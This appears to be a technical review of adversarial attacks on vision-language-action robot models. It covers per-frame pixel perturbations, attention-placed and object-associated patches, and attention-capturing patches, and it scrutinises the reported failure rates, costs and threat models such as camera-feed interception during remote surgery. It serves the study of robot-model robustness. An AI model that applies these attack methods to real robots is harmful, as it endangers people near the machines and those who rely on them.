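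In the example images, attention falls mainly on the robot arm. Because the attention comes from the encoder, ADVLA-TKM would select the same squares in a given frame whatever the instruction. The arm may well be a good place to attack. Wang, Xu and Li optimised UADA patches with a penalty for changing the features of tokens that show the robot. With a heavy penalty, the patches did about as little damage as random noise. But this experiment tested patches, and it doesn't establish that attention is the best way to find vulnerable squares.

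### Failure rates by budget and number of iterations

Zhang and colleagues attacked the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA and planned 500 episodes per suite. The table shows failure rates in per cent, averaged over the suites. Without an attack, the average failure rate is 23.5%.

| Budget | Iterations | Random noise | Plain ADVLA | ADVLA-AW | ADVLA-TKM | ADVLA-TKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.25 | 39.15 | 47.35 | 39.10 | 38.15 |
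| 4/255 | 4 | 25.15 | 90.70 | 92.40 | 91.38 | 87.53 |
| 4/255 | 5 | – | 99.60 | 100 | 99.60 | 99.70 |
| 4/255 | 6 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.60 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Random noise as strong as ADVLA's perturbation does almost nothing, so the damage comes from choosing the direction of each change. Thousands of small pixel errors have little effect on OpenVLA unless they all shift its features the same way.

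The experimenters increased the number of iterations with the budget, from two at 2/255 to eight at 8/255, so the rows at 2, 4 and 8/255 don't show the effect of amplitude alone. At 4/255, a single extra iteration raises the failure rate of plain ADVLA from 90.7% to 99.6%. The 39% failure rate at 2/255 may therefore be low only because the attack stopped after two steps. A run at 2/255 with 20 iterations would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

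The random start reduces the average change that two steps can make. Suppose the noise is uniform between −2/255 and +2/255, and the gradient pushes a colour value upwards at every step. A value that starts at +1/255 reaches the limit after one step, but one that starts at −2/255 only returns to its original level after two. On average, the values end up 1.5/255 above their original levels, which is three quarters of the budget. Real gradients sometimes change direction between steps, which would lower the average further.

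ADVLA-TKM also gives a surprising result. At 4/255, changing 25 squares works as well as changing all 256, even though changing the whole image gives the attacker about 150,000 colour values to work with instead of 14,700. The sparse version did 0.7 points better, a difference well within chance. Perhaps the selected squares account for nearly all of the effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't test 25 randomly chosen squares, so we can't tell whether using attention to choose them helps or whether any 25 would work as well.

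The published tables contain small inconsistencies. With 500 episodes, every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, but the rates on Long at 4/255 are listed as 98.5% for ADVLA-TKM and 96.9% for ADVLA-TKL. For plain ADVLA at five iterations, the paper prints an average of 99.75%, but the rates for the four suites average 99.6%, the figure used above. The table of iterations at 4/255 also repeats the random-noise results from 2/255. These inconsistencies don't undermine the finding that the attack works, but they make differences of a fraction of a percentage point between variants unreliable.

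The failure rates without an attack match those that OpenVLA's developers published, to the decimal, so they may come from that earlier paper rather than a new run. Pang and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 31.25% for OpenVLA on the same four suites, nearly eight points higher, so the set-up evidently affects the baseline. The random-noise runs, at 24% to 25%, are a safer comparison for ADVLA. The plain attack at 2/255 raises the failure rate about 15 points above theirs.

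### Why attention weighting shouldn't help

ADVLA-AW has the largest apparent advantage of any variant. The table below gives the failure rates at 2/255 for each suite, in per cent.

| Suite | Random noise | Plain ADVLA | ADVLA-AW | ADVLA-TKM | ADVLA-TKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17.8 | 30.4 | 39.6 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Object | 11.4 | 30.2 | 38.8 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Goal | 21.0 | 36.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
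| Long | 46.8 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.0 |

Weighting raises the average from 39.15% to 47.35% and helps in every suite. With 2,000 independent episodes per variant, this gap would be about five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The update rule doesn't explain it either. Softmax makes every attention weight positive, so multiplying the gradient by the weights changes its size but not its sign, and PGD uses only the sign. For example, if a colour value has a gradient of −0.003 and an attention weight of 0.02, the product is −0.00006, which is still negative, so the value moves down by 1/255 as it would without the weight. As described, ADVLA-AW and plain ADVLA should produce the same perturbation from the same starting noise.

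There are two small exceptions. Bicubic interpolation can undershoot near a sharp peak and give the enlarged map a few negative values, which would move those pixels against the gradient. A very small product could also round to zero, in which case the pixel wouldn't move. Both should weaken the attack.

The likeliest explanation is that the code differs from the formula. If it multiplied the step by a rescaled attention map after taking the sign, pixels with high attention could move by more than 1/255 at a time. Larger steps would help most when the attacker has only two iterations, and the advantage does shrink to 1.7 points at 4/255, although there is also less room for improvement there. The update might instead use the gradient's size. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of PGD without the sign function, and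 attention weights would change that update. The ADVLA paper doesn't address the problem, so its results can't support the claim that weighting the gradient by attention strengthens a sign-based attack.

### Does the perturbation stay within its limits?

The central claim about ADVLA-TKM is that it perturbs under 10% of the visual tokens and changes each colour value by at most 4/255, but the method as written doesn't guarantee either limit.

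Whether the perturbation stays within the 10% limit depends on the starting noise. In the published algorithm, the attacker adds noise to the whole image and then multiplies only the gradient by the mask. The unselected squares would keep their initial noise, so all 256 visual tokens would differ from the clean frame and only the optimised part of the change would be sparse. However, the caption to the example images describes noise on the selected squares alone, which suggests that the code may also mask the starting noise. The attack would still work then, because noise in 25 squares is enough to move the features off the minimum.

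This probably has little effect on the failure rate, since random noise over the whole image is nearly harmless. It matters more for a defence that tries to recover the scene from the squares an attacker left unchanged, because there are no such squares if the noise covers the whole frame.

The amplitude limit has a similar problem. PGD normally adds a step to the perturbation so far and then clips the total to the budget. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) write their attack's update this way in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*. In the ADVLA formulas, the attacker instead clips each step to the budget and then adds it to the image. A step of 1/255 is below the 4/255 budget, so the clipping has no effect and the changes can accumulate past the budget. Each iteration does end by projecting the image "back to valid range",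 but that could mean either the budget or the range of colours an image can hold.

The next table compares the two readings at a nominal budget of 4/255, assuming uniform starting noise and a gradient that always pushes each value in the same direction. It leaves out values already close to black or white.

| Iterations | Failure rate of plain ADVLA | Average shift if the total is clipped | Average shift if only the steps are clipped | Largest possible change if only the steps are clipped |
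|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.7% | 3.0/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 3.4/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 |
| 6 | 100% | 3.75/255 | 6/255 | 10/255 |

The failure rate should rise with more iterations whether the attack clips each step or the total perturbation, so we can't tell from the results which version was run. If only the steps were clipped, the attack that reached 100% at six iterations could have exceeded its stated budget by a factor of 2.5. Ordinary PGD code clips the total, so the mistake may well be only in the formulas. In either case, the 8/255 result would leave little doubt that OpenVLA is vulnerable to faint perturbations, but confirming the specific claim of near-total failure at 4/255 would require checking the code.

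### How fast is it?

An ADVLA iteration takes about 0.06 seconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on the same type of GPU to make one UADA patch for the Spatial suite.

ADVLA needs less computation than UADA because its gradient stops at the projector. The attacker can compute the perturbation without running the language model, which UADA requires.

But 0.06 seconds is the cost of one iteration on one frame, while 15 hours is the full cost of a patch that then works on every frame. Six iterations take 0.36 seconds, and the attacker has to spend them again each time the camera captures an image. Fifteen hours is 54,000 seconds, so the two attacks cost the same after

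$$\frac{54{,}000}{6\times 0.06} = 150{,}000\ \text{frames}$$

If an episode lasts 200 frames, that is 750 episodes, or one and a half runs through a LIBERO suite. ADVLA would take 72 seconds to attack a single episode, so it is far quicker for a developer who wants a rough test of a new model. It would take 40 hours to attack all four suites, which would have 2,000 episodes of the same length. One UADA patch could cover all four, since Wang and colleagues found that patches made on the Long suite also caused failures on the other three.

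The delay is another problem on a moving robot. At 0.36 seconds per frame, the attacker can process fewer than three frames a second, not counting the time OpenVLA needs. A simulator waits for the next action, but a physical robot would slow down or act on an old image. The attacker would also need a GPU with about 17 GB of memory connected to the camera feed.

Faint perturbations don't always need to be recomputed for every frame. Jin and colleagues tested this in the laboratory on a da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had to pick up a piece of foam, which stood in for dead tissue, and drop it into a container. They compared PGD, run through the whole policy on every frame, with a fixed perturbation computed in advance from the training data. They tested both attacks on π0 and on two policies that don't take written instructions, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Each success figure comes from ten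 trials.

| Policy | Successes without attack | With a fixed perturbation | With a new perturbation per frame | Time per frame, fixed | Time per frame, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.1 ms | 84 ms |
| Diffusion Policy | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0.1 ms | 4,642 ms |
| π0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 ms | 3,050 ms |

On π0, the only VLA model of the three, the fixed perturbation did as much damage as one recomputed for every frame, which took three seconds each time. The other two policies succeeded in five or six of ten trials under the fixed perturbation and in none under the recomputed one. Ten trials for each combination of policy and perturbation is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

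Jin and colleagues also trained a small network to generate a new perturbation in a single pass. Against π0, it took 7.8 milliseconds per frame, and the robot again failed all ten trials. This attack had no L∞ budget. Training instead pushed the perturbations to resemble ordinary changes in brightness and contrast, so they altered the picture more than PGD's did. The result suggests that an attacker with access to the policy's weights and training data could do the slow computation beforehand and still adapt to each frame.

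The attack by Ye and colleagues goes further, using a fixed perturbation to make the robot carry out a different task. They optimise one pattern over the whole image, with a budget of 8/255. To do this, they repeatedly run the robot in simulation and correct the perturbation where progress towards the attacker's task stalls. The attacker then adds this pattern to the camera image every time the model computes an action. Averaged over five VLA models, the robot completed the attacker's task in 85.2% of episodes on the scene layouts used for optimisation and 75.9% on new ones. The robot almost never completed that task when random noise of the same strength was used instead.

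For one of the models, making such a perturbation took about 89 minutes per task on an A100 GPU. Going by its timings, ADVLA could attack roughly 15,000 frames in that time, although the hardware differs. Ye and colleagues assume white-box access, allow twice ADVLA's main budget, and need a separate perturbation for each model and each pair of tasks. Their results still show that faint attacks on VLA models don't have to be recomputed at every frame. ADVLA's does because it optimises each perturbation to maximise the loss on a single image, without trying to make it work on the next.

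### Control of the camera feed

To use ADVLA, an attacker has to intercept each frame before it reaches the model, compute the perturbation and pass on the altered frame. They can't print the perturbation in advance because it depends on an image the camera hasn't captured yet. Lighting, printing and camera noise would probably also obscure changes of only 4/255 in the chosen pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the attack to the digital domain and tested it only in simulation.

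ADVLA's attacker must have broken into the robot's software or network, but doesn't have to enter the room as someone placing a sticker would. With that access, the attacker could also blank the image, freeze it, or replay an old recording, and the robot would probably fail without the attacker computing any gradients. A faint perturbation is worth the extra work mainly when a person or a monitoring program is watching the same feed and would notice these cruder methods.

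Remote surgery is one such case. Jin and colleagues consider a surgeon who supervises a partly automated robot through live video, while an attacker alters the video as it crosses a shared network. They cite earlier work in which researchers intercepted a surgeon's commands through a teleoperation protocol with no authentication, so an attack through the network is plausible. Their own trials, however, assumed that the attacker already had access to the video stream.

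Recomputing the perturbation for each frame may make it easier to notice, because the noise changes between frames. Jin and colleagues measured the similarity of successive attacked frames on a scale where 1 means identical structure. In the attack meant to disrupt Diffusion Policy, the fixed perturbation scored 0.989 and per-frame PGD scored 0.936. On π0 the scores were nearly equal, at 0.993 and 0.991. ADVLA has no comparable measurement, and the evidence that its perturbations are almost invisible is a set of example images in which the noise has been amplified for display.

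An attacker might also interfere with the camera itself. *Phantom Menace* (2025) studies attacks that inject lasers, ultrasound or electromagnetic waves into a robot's sensors. The attacker can switch these signals on and off, and they alter the camera's output without any access to the robot's software. However, ADVLA-TKM must set 14,700 colour values to particular levels in every frame, and an attacker probably could not control a beam or radio signal that finely.

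## How can attention decide where a fixed patch is placed?

ADVLA selects new squares for every frame, but someone who sticks a patch in a robot's workspace has to choose one fixed spot for it. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's text-to-vision attention to choose that spot. (Xiaofei Wang led this paper, and a different team led by Taowen Wang wrote the UADA paper.) Lu and colleagues avoid choosing a spot by using a universal patch.

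### One patch from the first few frames

The attacker watches the first K frames of an episode, where K is between 10 and 40, along with the robot's actions and hand positions. The attacker uses these frames to compute a single patch that stays in the same place until the episode ends. Episodes can last up to 220 steps on LIBERO's Spatial suite and 520 on Long, so even 40 frames cover only a small part of a long task. The patch has to work on frames the attacker never saw, including ones where the robot has already gone off course.

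The attack by Xiaofei Wang and colleagues needs close to white-box access in practice, because it uses the attention weights inside the language model and gradients from those weights and from the predicted actions back to the image. Wang and colleagues describe this access as partial and gray-box, but the attack limits how much of the episode the attacker sees far more than how much of the model.

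Timing is a problem for the realistic scenario. With 30 frames, making the patch takes 47 to 53 seconds on an H100 GPU, compared with 351 to 783 seconds when the attacker optimises over the whole episode. A simulation can be paused while the patch is made, but a real robot keeps moving. In one of the real-robot set-ups in *OpenVLA*, the arm was controlled at five actions a second. At that rate, even without counting printing time, the patch would be ready about 65 steps after the time limit on a Spatial task, and with at most ten steps left on Object and Goal. The attack makes more sense against a robot that repeats the same job, because the attacker can film the start of one run and sabotage a later one. The simulations don't test that case, because they apply each patch to the rest of the episode it came from.

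### The sliding window

To place the patch, the attacker takes the last frame seen and adds up the text-to-vision attention over all heads. This gives one weight $A_{z,(i,j)}$ for each instruction token $z$ and each visual token at row $i$, column $j$. The attacker keeps only the largest weight that any word gives to a visual token:

$$S[i,j] = \max_z A_{z,(i,j)}$$

A square window of $s\times s$ visual tokens then slides over this map, and the patch goes where the total inside the window is highest:

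$$(i^\star,j^\star) = \arg\max_{i,j}\ \sum_{p=i}^{i+s-1}\ \sum_{q=j}^{j+s-1} S[p,q]$$

Suppose the map had only sixteen cells and the window covered 2×2 of them:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0\\ 1&3&4&0\\ 0&3&2&1\\ 5&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The window has nine possible positions. Row by row, their totals are 6, 8 and 4, then 7, 12 and 7, then 8, 5 and 3. The central window has the highest total, 3 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 12, although the largest single cell, the 5, is in the bottom-left corner. The window that includes this corner totals only 8 because the cells around it have low values. Top-K selection, which ADVLA uses, would instead take the four highest cells wherever they are. These are 5, 4, 3 and 3, which total 15, so it would include the corner and leave out the 2. The sliding window covers less attention than top-K selection, but it gives a shape that someone could print and put on a table.

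In the actual attack, the window is 42×42 pixels, which is 3.5% of OpenVLA's image. Its edges line up with the token grid, so the patch covers exactly 3×3 visual tokens. The window has 196 possible positions.

Taking the maximum over words favours squares that get strong attention from even one word. If "mug" gives a square a weight of 0.20 and nine other words give it 0.01 each, the square scores 0.20. A square that gets 0.05 from each of the ten words scores only 0.05, although its average weight is higher (0.05 against 0.029). The rule counts all words equally, so strong attention from "the" raises a square's score as much as strong attention from "mug".

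Averaging attention over all K frames, instead of using only the last one, made little difference at K = 10, where the average failure rate was 58.0% with averaging and 58.7% with the last frame. At K = 30, using the last frame caused more failures, 81.0% compared with 77.7%. The robot's hand moves during those 30 frames, so older attention maps may point to places that no longer matter.

### What the patch is optimised to do

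Once the position is fixed, the attacker optimises the pixels with two losses.

One loss moves the model's attention away from the objects that the instruction names. For each noun, the attacker adds up the attention from the tokens that form the word and computes its centre on the grid, a weighted average of positions. If the centre for "bowl" lies at column 5, row 6 on the clean frame and at column 9, row 9 with the patch, it has moved 4 columns and 3 rows, and the squared distance is 25. With $d_{n,t}$ as this distance for noun $n$ on frame $t$, the attacker minimises

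$$L_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_n d_{n,t}^2$$

The loss pushes attention far away without specifying where it should go. In the example images, it ends up on the background or next to the patch. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues treat this displacement as a proxy for changes in how the model links words to objects, and don't claim that it explains the model's decisions.

The other loss bends the robot's path. The attacker samples 100 random directions in space and extends the hand's path in a straight line along each. They fit a smooth curve through each extended path and measure its sharpest bend. Curvature is zero on a straight line and high in a tight turn, so if the hand has been moving steadily to the right, carrying on to the right adds nothing, while doubling back adds a great deal. The attacker picks the direction $d_{u^\star}$ that increases the curvature most and minimises

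$$L_{\text{traj}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos\big(\hat{\text{Dir}}^{(t)}, d_{u^\star}\big)$$

where $\hat{\text{Dir}}^{(t)}$ is the direction of movement that the model predicts on frame $t$ with the patch in view. This amounts to a targeted attack in which geometry picks the target. UPA, by contrast, pushes each movement away from the correct direction for that particular frame. On the Long suite, the new patch usually turned the first predicted movement by 30° to 60°, so it deflected the hand substantially but didn't reverse it.

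The effect of the number of sampled directions is hard to explain. The average failure rate at K = 30 was 44.6% with 50 directions and about 80% with 100. Yet the closest of 50 random directions to a given ideal direction is typically about 16° away, and the closest of 100 is about 11° away. A 5° difference shouldn't change the failure rate that much. Leaving out the trajectory loss gave about 67%, so a slightly less precise target seems to have been worse than no target. The paper doesn't discuss this.

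### Failure rates for K = 10 to 40

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested the attack on the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA, with 1,000 episodes per suite. They gave UADA, UPA and TMA the same K frames and 50 optimisation steps. The table shows the reported attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the suites.

| Attack | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 23.6 | 42.4 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
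| UPA | 34.1 | 42.8 | 55.9 | 55.1 |
| TMA | 33.1 | 42.8 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention-placed patch | 58.7 | 72.7 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

The older attacks do poorly here because they have little data and computing time. They cause near-total failure when given a whole dataset and hours of computing. Under these limits, the attention-placed patch leads by at least 22 points on average for every number of frames K. It falls behind in only one of the sixteen combinations of suite and K, on Spatial with ten frames, where it reached 33.4% and UPA reached 35.2%. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues suggest that the short, constrained movements on Spatial let the robot correct small errors before the task ends. Using more than 30 frames doesn't help further, which they attribute to the patch having less of the episode left to influence.

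The paper doesn't give the positions of the older attacks' patches. When Taowen Wang and colleagues introduced those attacks, they kept the patches clear of the objects and the robot. If the newer experiments kept that practice, the lead may come partly from the patch's position and partly from the new losses, and these results can't show how much each contributes.

### Episodes that fail anyway

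Xiaofei Wang and colleagues define attack success as one minus the success rate under attack. This measure counts episodes that the robot would have failed without a patch, and the paper doesn't report the failure rate without a patch for its simulations. OpenVLA's developers measured that rate as 46.3% on Long, which makes several of the paper's reported values puzzling.

| Attack on the Long suite | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 |
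|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | 12.0 | 47.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| UPA | 37.3 | 42.7 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| TMA | 32.3 | 45.1 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Attention-placed patch | 71.0 | 73.8 | 86.6 | 89.1 |

Six of the failure rates are below the robot's usual 46.3%. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain TMA's 45.1% and 44.4%. UADA's 12.0% is too low for chance to explain, and an attack is unlikely to reduce failures to a quarter of the usual rate.

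The team may have left out episodes that fail without an attack. One sign of this is that their second measure, which also gives partial credit for delays, compares the time a task takes with and without an attack, so it needs an unattacked run that reached the goal. If they did filter the episodes, 12.0% would be the share of otherwise successful episodes that the patch caused to fail. Assuming that the excluded episodes would still fail under attack, the overall failure rate would be 46.3% plus 12.0% of the remaining 53.7%, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 94% for the attention-placed patch at K = 40.

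Alternatively, their copies of OpenVLA may have failed less often than the developers' did. If the definition is taken literally and the developers' clean rate applies, the attention-placed patch raised failure on Long by 43 points at K = 40. The choice of explanation affects the absolute rates but not the gap between attacks, provided that all four were tested on the same episodes.

The measure that gives credit for delays is 73.3% for UADA on Long with ten frames. Only 12.0% of episodes failed, so the other 88% must have used, on average, about 70% of their spare time before the limit. The patch would then have slowed the robot drastically in most episodes but rarely stopped it, which is possible but odd.

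### How much do placement and the two losses contribute?

To test the placement rule, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues moved the patch to random positions on the ten Goal tasks and kept everything else the same. They report that attention-based placement consistently caused more failures, but they don't give the size of the difference in the text. Random placement is a weak baseline, since much of a camera frame may show only table and background. They leave comparisons with better placement rules for future work.

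A patch in the most attended region may also hide an object the robot needs to see. The paper reports no test of a plain grey square or random pattern in the same position, so readers can't tell how much of the patch's effect comes from covering the object. Taowen Wang and colleagues tested patches of random noise, which raised OpenVLA's average failure rate only from 23.5% to 28.3%. But those patches were placed away from the objects and the robot, so the result doesn't apply to a patch that may cover them.

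At K = 30, the average failure rate was 81.0% with both losses, 67.0% without the trajectory loss and 64.2% without the attention loss. An attention-placed patch trained with only the trajectory loss is therefore about five points ahead of UADA, and the rest of the full method's lead depends on combining the losses. With ten frames, however, leaving out one of the losses slightly raised the failure rate on Spatial and on Goal.

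Simple image processing barely weakened the patch. The average failure rate at K = 30 was 79.2% after JPEG compression and 80.2% after blurring.

### A second model and a real arm

The clean failure rate matters far less for the second victim, Hume, because without an attack it fails only 1.4% of LIBERO tasks on average, and 3.3% on Long. *Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with two parts that run at different speeds. The slow part proposes five candidate movements from the camera images and the instruction, estimates the value of each and selects the best. The fast part has its own small vision encoder and refines the selected movement.

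With the attention-placed patch, Hume failed about 60% of episodes at K = 10 and 84% at K = 30. On Long, it failed 84.5% at K = 30, and hardly any of those failures can be on tasks it would have failed anyway. Choosing among five candidates evidently didn't protect Hume, perhaps because it computes and scores all five from the same corrupted image. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues didn't run UADA, UPA or TMA on Hume, so these results show that the attack works on another design, but not that it beats those three there.

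They also tested a printed patch on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm controlled by OpenVLA, with an overhead camera. The patch measured 18×18 cm and stood on a rigid support, roughly facing the camera. Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without.

| Task | Successes without the patch | Successes with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 36 of 50 (72%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
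| Move the toy tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 29 of 50 (58%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |

These trials are better evidence than the earlier UR10e trials because they include the same arm's success rate on the same tasks without a patch. The drops of 60 and 50 percentage points can't plausibly be due to chance. However, the trials didn't include a board of the same size with a harmless picture on it, and an unfamiliar panel in the workspace might disturb OpenVLA by itself.

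### Placing the patch under an object

An attacker who knows the task may not need an attention map to place the patch. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), which puts a flat patch 25 cm square on the surface beneath an object that the robot has to handle. The object stays visible on top of the patch, so the attack doesn't work by hiding it. Moving the same patch under another object changes which part of the task goes wrong.

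The attacker optimises the patch on FastWAM, a surrogate with known parameters. FastWAM is a world action model, a type of robot model that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Before it outputs a sequence of 32 actions, it represents them as 32 hidden vectors. Let $H_c$ hold these vectors for the clean scene and $H_p$ for the scene with the patch. Liu and colleagues tried two measures of the difference and made a separate patch with each:

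$$D_R = \frac{\|H_p-H_c\|}{\|H_c\|}, \qquad D_C = 1-\cos(H_p,H_c)$$

The attacker maximises either $D_R$ or $D_C$. If the patch doubled every number in $H_c$, $D_R$ would be 1 and $D_C$ would be 0. ADVLA's cosine loss compares visual tokens, whereas OAPA compares the last representation before the action. Neither $D_R$ nor $D_C$ specifies a particular wrong movement, so one patch can work on tasks that require quite different movements.

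OAPA also addresses a problem left open by the EDPA experiments, which used a separately optimised patch for each camera. During optimisation, Liu and colleagues projected the same square into the main and wrist views with the right perspective, and used scene depth to work out where objects covered it. They optimised each patch for 8,000 steps on the ten Long tasks, varying its rotation, brightness and contrast. They then placed it in the simulated scene as a real surface for the whole episode.

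The table gives percentage failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 400 episodes per cell. Liu and colleagues adapted four other patch attacks to use the same surrogate, patch size and placement, and the table shows only the strongest of these for each model.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Strongest other attack | OAPA ($D_R$) | OAPA ($D_C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 4.5 | 37.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
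| LaWAM | 1.0 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 58.3 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5 | 14.0 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 12.5 | 44.8 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| π0 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

The attacker used no information from the last four models, so these are black-box results. The effects are substantial, but the lead over the strongest rival is clear only on LaWAM and π0. With 400 episodes, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 50% is about 3.5 points. Failure rates also vary widely around the average. With the $D_C$ patch, which Liu and colleagues had optimised on the Long suite, OpenVLA-OFT failed 90% of Long tasks but only 20% of Spatial tasks.

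The attention-placed attack lacks a random-patch control. An unoptimised pattern under the object raised FastWAM's failure rate by 33 percentage points and π0's by 17, so part of a patch's damage comes from putting any strange square there.

Liu and colleagues also moved the finished patches to three fixed spots on the table: lower left, centre and lower right. The centre was usually the most damaging. On π0, the $D_R$ patch caused 50% failure at the centre and 75.8% under the object. Across the five models, the failure rate with this patch was 26 to 41 percentage points higher under the object than at the most damaging fixed spot. On FastWAM, even the random patch under the object did more damage (37.8%) than the optimised patches did at any fixed spot (at most 26.8%). The comparison favours the object position because the attacker had optimised the patches for it, and a patch optimised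 for the centre might do better there.

In the six Long tasks that involve two movable objects, Liu and colleagues put the patch under the object that the instruction mentions second, without changing the pattern. Across the five models, the robot completed the whole task in 10 of 300 episodes with the $D_R$ patch and 7 of 300 with the $D_C$ patch. In 87% and 90% of the failed episodes, respectively, it still handled the first object correctly, although the patch was already in the scene. This is good evidence that the patch mainly disrupts actions near it. The effect was less selective on π0, which handled the first object correctly in 63% and 69% of its failures.

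Liu and colleagues report that printed versions of both patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials.

OAPA's attacker has to know which objects the task involves and where they start. The attention-placed attack can find a location from the instruction and the image, but it needs the victim model's internal weights. The two methods may often put the patch in similar places, since instruction words tend to attend to prominent objects. None of the three fixed spots in the OAPA experiments came from an attention map, and Xiaofei Wang and colleagues compared their placement only with random positions. Neither paper therefore shows whether attention finds a better place for a patch than knowing which object the robot has to pick up.

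## How can a patch draw the model's attention to itself?

An attacker puts the attention-placed patch where the model already attends. The attacker can instead optimise the patch's pixels to draw the model's attention to the patch, wherever it is. This is one of the goals of UPA-RFAS, the universal patch attack that Lu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The idea predates attacks on robots and depends on a property of the softmax function.

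### Why one token can take so much attention

Suppose a token gives all 256 visual tokens the same score, so each receives 1/256 of its visual attention, or about 0.4%. If an attacker raises one of those scores by 5, that token's share becomes

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+255} \approx \frac{148.4}{403.4} \approx 37\%$$

Each of the other 255 tokens falls from 0.39% to 0.25%. A rise of 10 would give the single token about 99%.

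A patch usually controls several tokens. Before any rotation, a 50×50 patch completely covers four to nine of OpenVLA's squares. If the attention scores of nine squares each rise by 5, the patch receives 84% of the visual attention. A rise of only 2.8 in each would be enough for 37%.

The score can rise by 5 without a large change to any one number in the key, because it adds up contributions from all of them. If every number in the query is 1 and the key has 64 numbers, increasing each number in the key by 0.625 raises the dot product by 40, and dividing by $\sqrt{64}$ gives 5. With 256 numbers, an increase of about 0.31 in each has the same effect.

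This calculation covers only one query, and a patch would have to attract many at once. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how a single key can do that. In trained vision transformers, the family of image networks that includes DINOv2 and SigLIP, the queries can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. Moving one key towards the query cluster then raises its score with nearly every query.

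In a simplified simulation, a patch could draw attention more easily when vectors were longer, learned weights were larger and the average input was further from zero. Training produces large weights. In the first layer of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

### Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool

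*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an attack on image classifiers, explicitly aimed for this kind of capture. It chose a 16×16 square that received a lot of attention in the clean image, then optimised the square's pixels to increase both the classification error and the attention it received from other squares.

The benefit of the attention term was modest and depended on how its loss was combined with the classification loss. On DeiT-B, another vision transformer, accuracy under attack was 22.1% without the term. Simply adding the two losses made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 63.5%. Removing the part of the attention gradient that opposed the classification gradient brought accuracy down to 19.0%. Choosing the square by attention had a similarly small effect, with accuracy at 22.1% for that square and 24.8% for a randomly chosen one.

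Lovisotto and colleagues identified a weakness in Patch-Fool's attention loss. It uses the weights after the softmax, where the slope of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$. At a weight of 1/256 the slope is only 0.004, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker until the token already has substantial attention. Ordinary attacks also get a weak gradient through the attention weights. In the models that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, it was typically about twenty times smaller than the gradient through the values, so PGD mostly changed what a token contributes rather than how much attention it gets.

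Their own attack, Attention-Fool, raises the scores before the softmax, where this slope doesn't arise. They compared the losses on 1,000 images, each with a 16×16 patch in the corner covering 0.5% of the image. All four attacks used PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table gives the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly.

| What the patch maximises | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
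|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Patch-Fool's loss | 17.5 | 52.9 |
| Classification error only | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| Classification error and scores from all tokens | 0.1 | 19.3 |
| Classification error and scores from the class token | 0.1 | 13.1 |

The class token is an extra token that gathers evidence for the final label. Targeting it improved the attack on both models, but targeting every token made the attack on DeiT-B slightly worse, so it evidently matters which token's attention the patch captures. Patch-Fool's loss did worse than using no attention term, though part of that gap may come from how the comparison combined the two goals, since Fu and colleagues found Patch-Fool to be sensitive to this.

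Attention-Fool had its most striking results on DETR, a network that finds objects in images. On one version, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image cut detection quality from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, even when the attacker optimised only the attention scores. The patch was in a corner, and the scoring ignored boxes that mostly overlapped it, so the patch was disrupting detection elsewhere in the image. But on another version of DETR, a smaller patch optimised in the same way was no better than an ordinary attack, so capturing attention isn't always enough.

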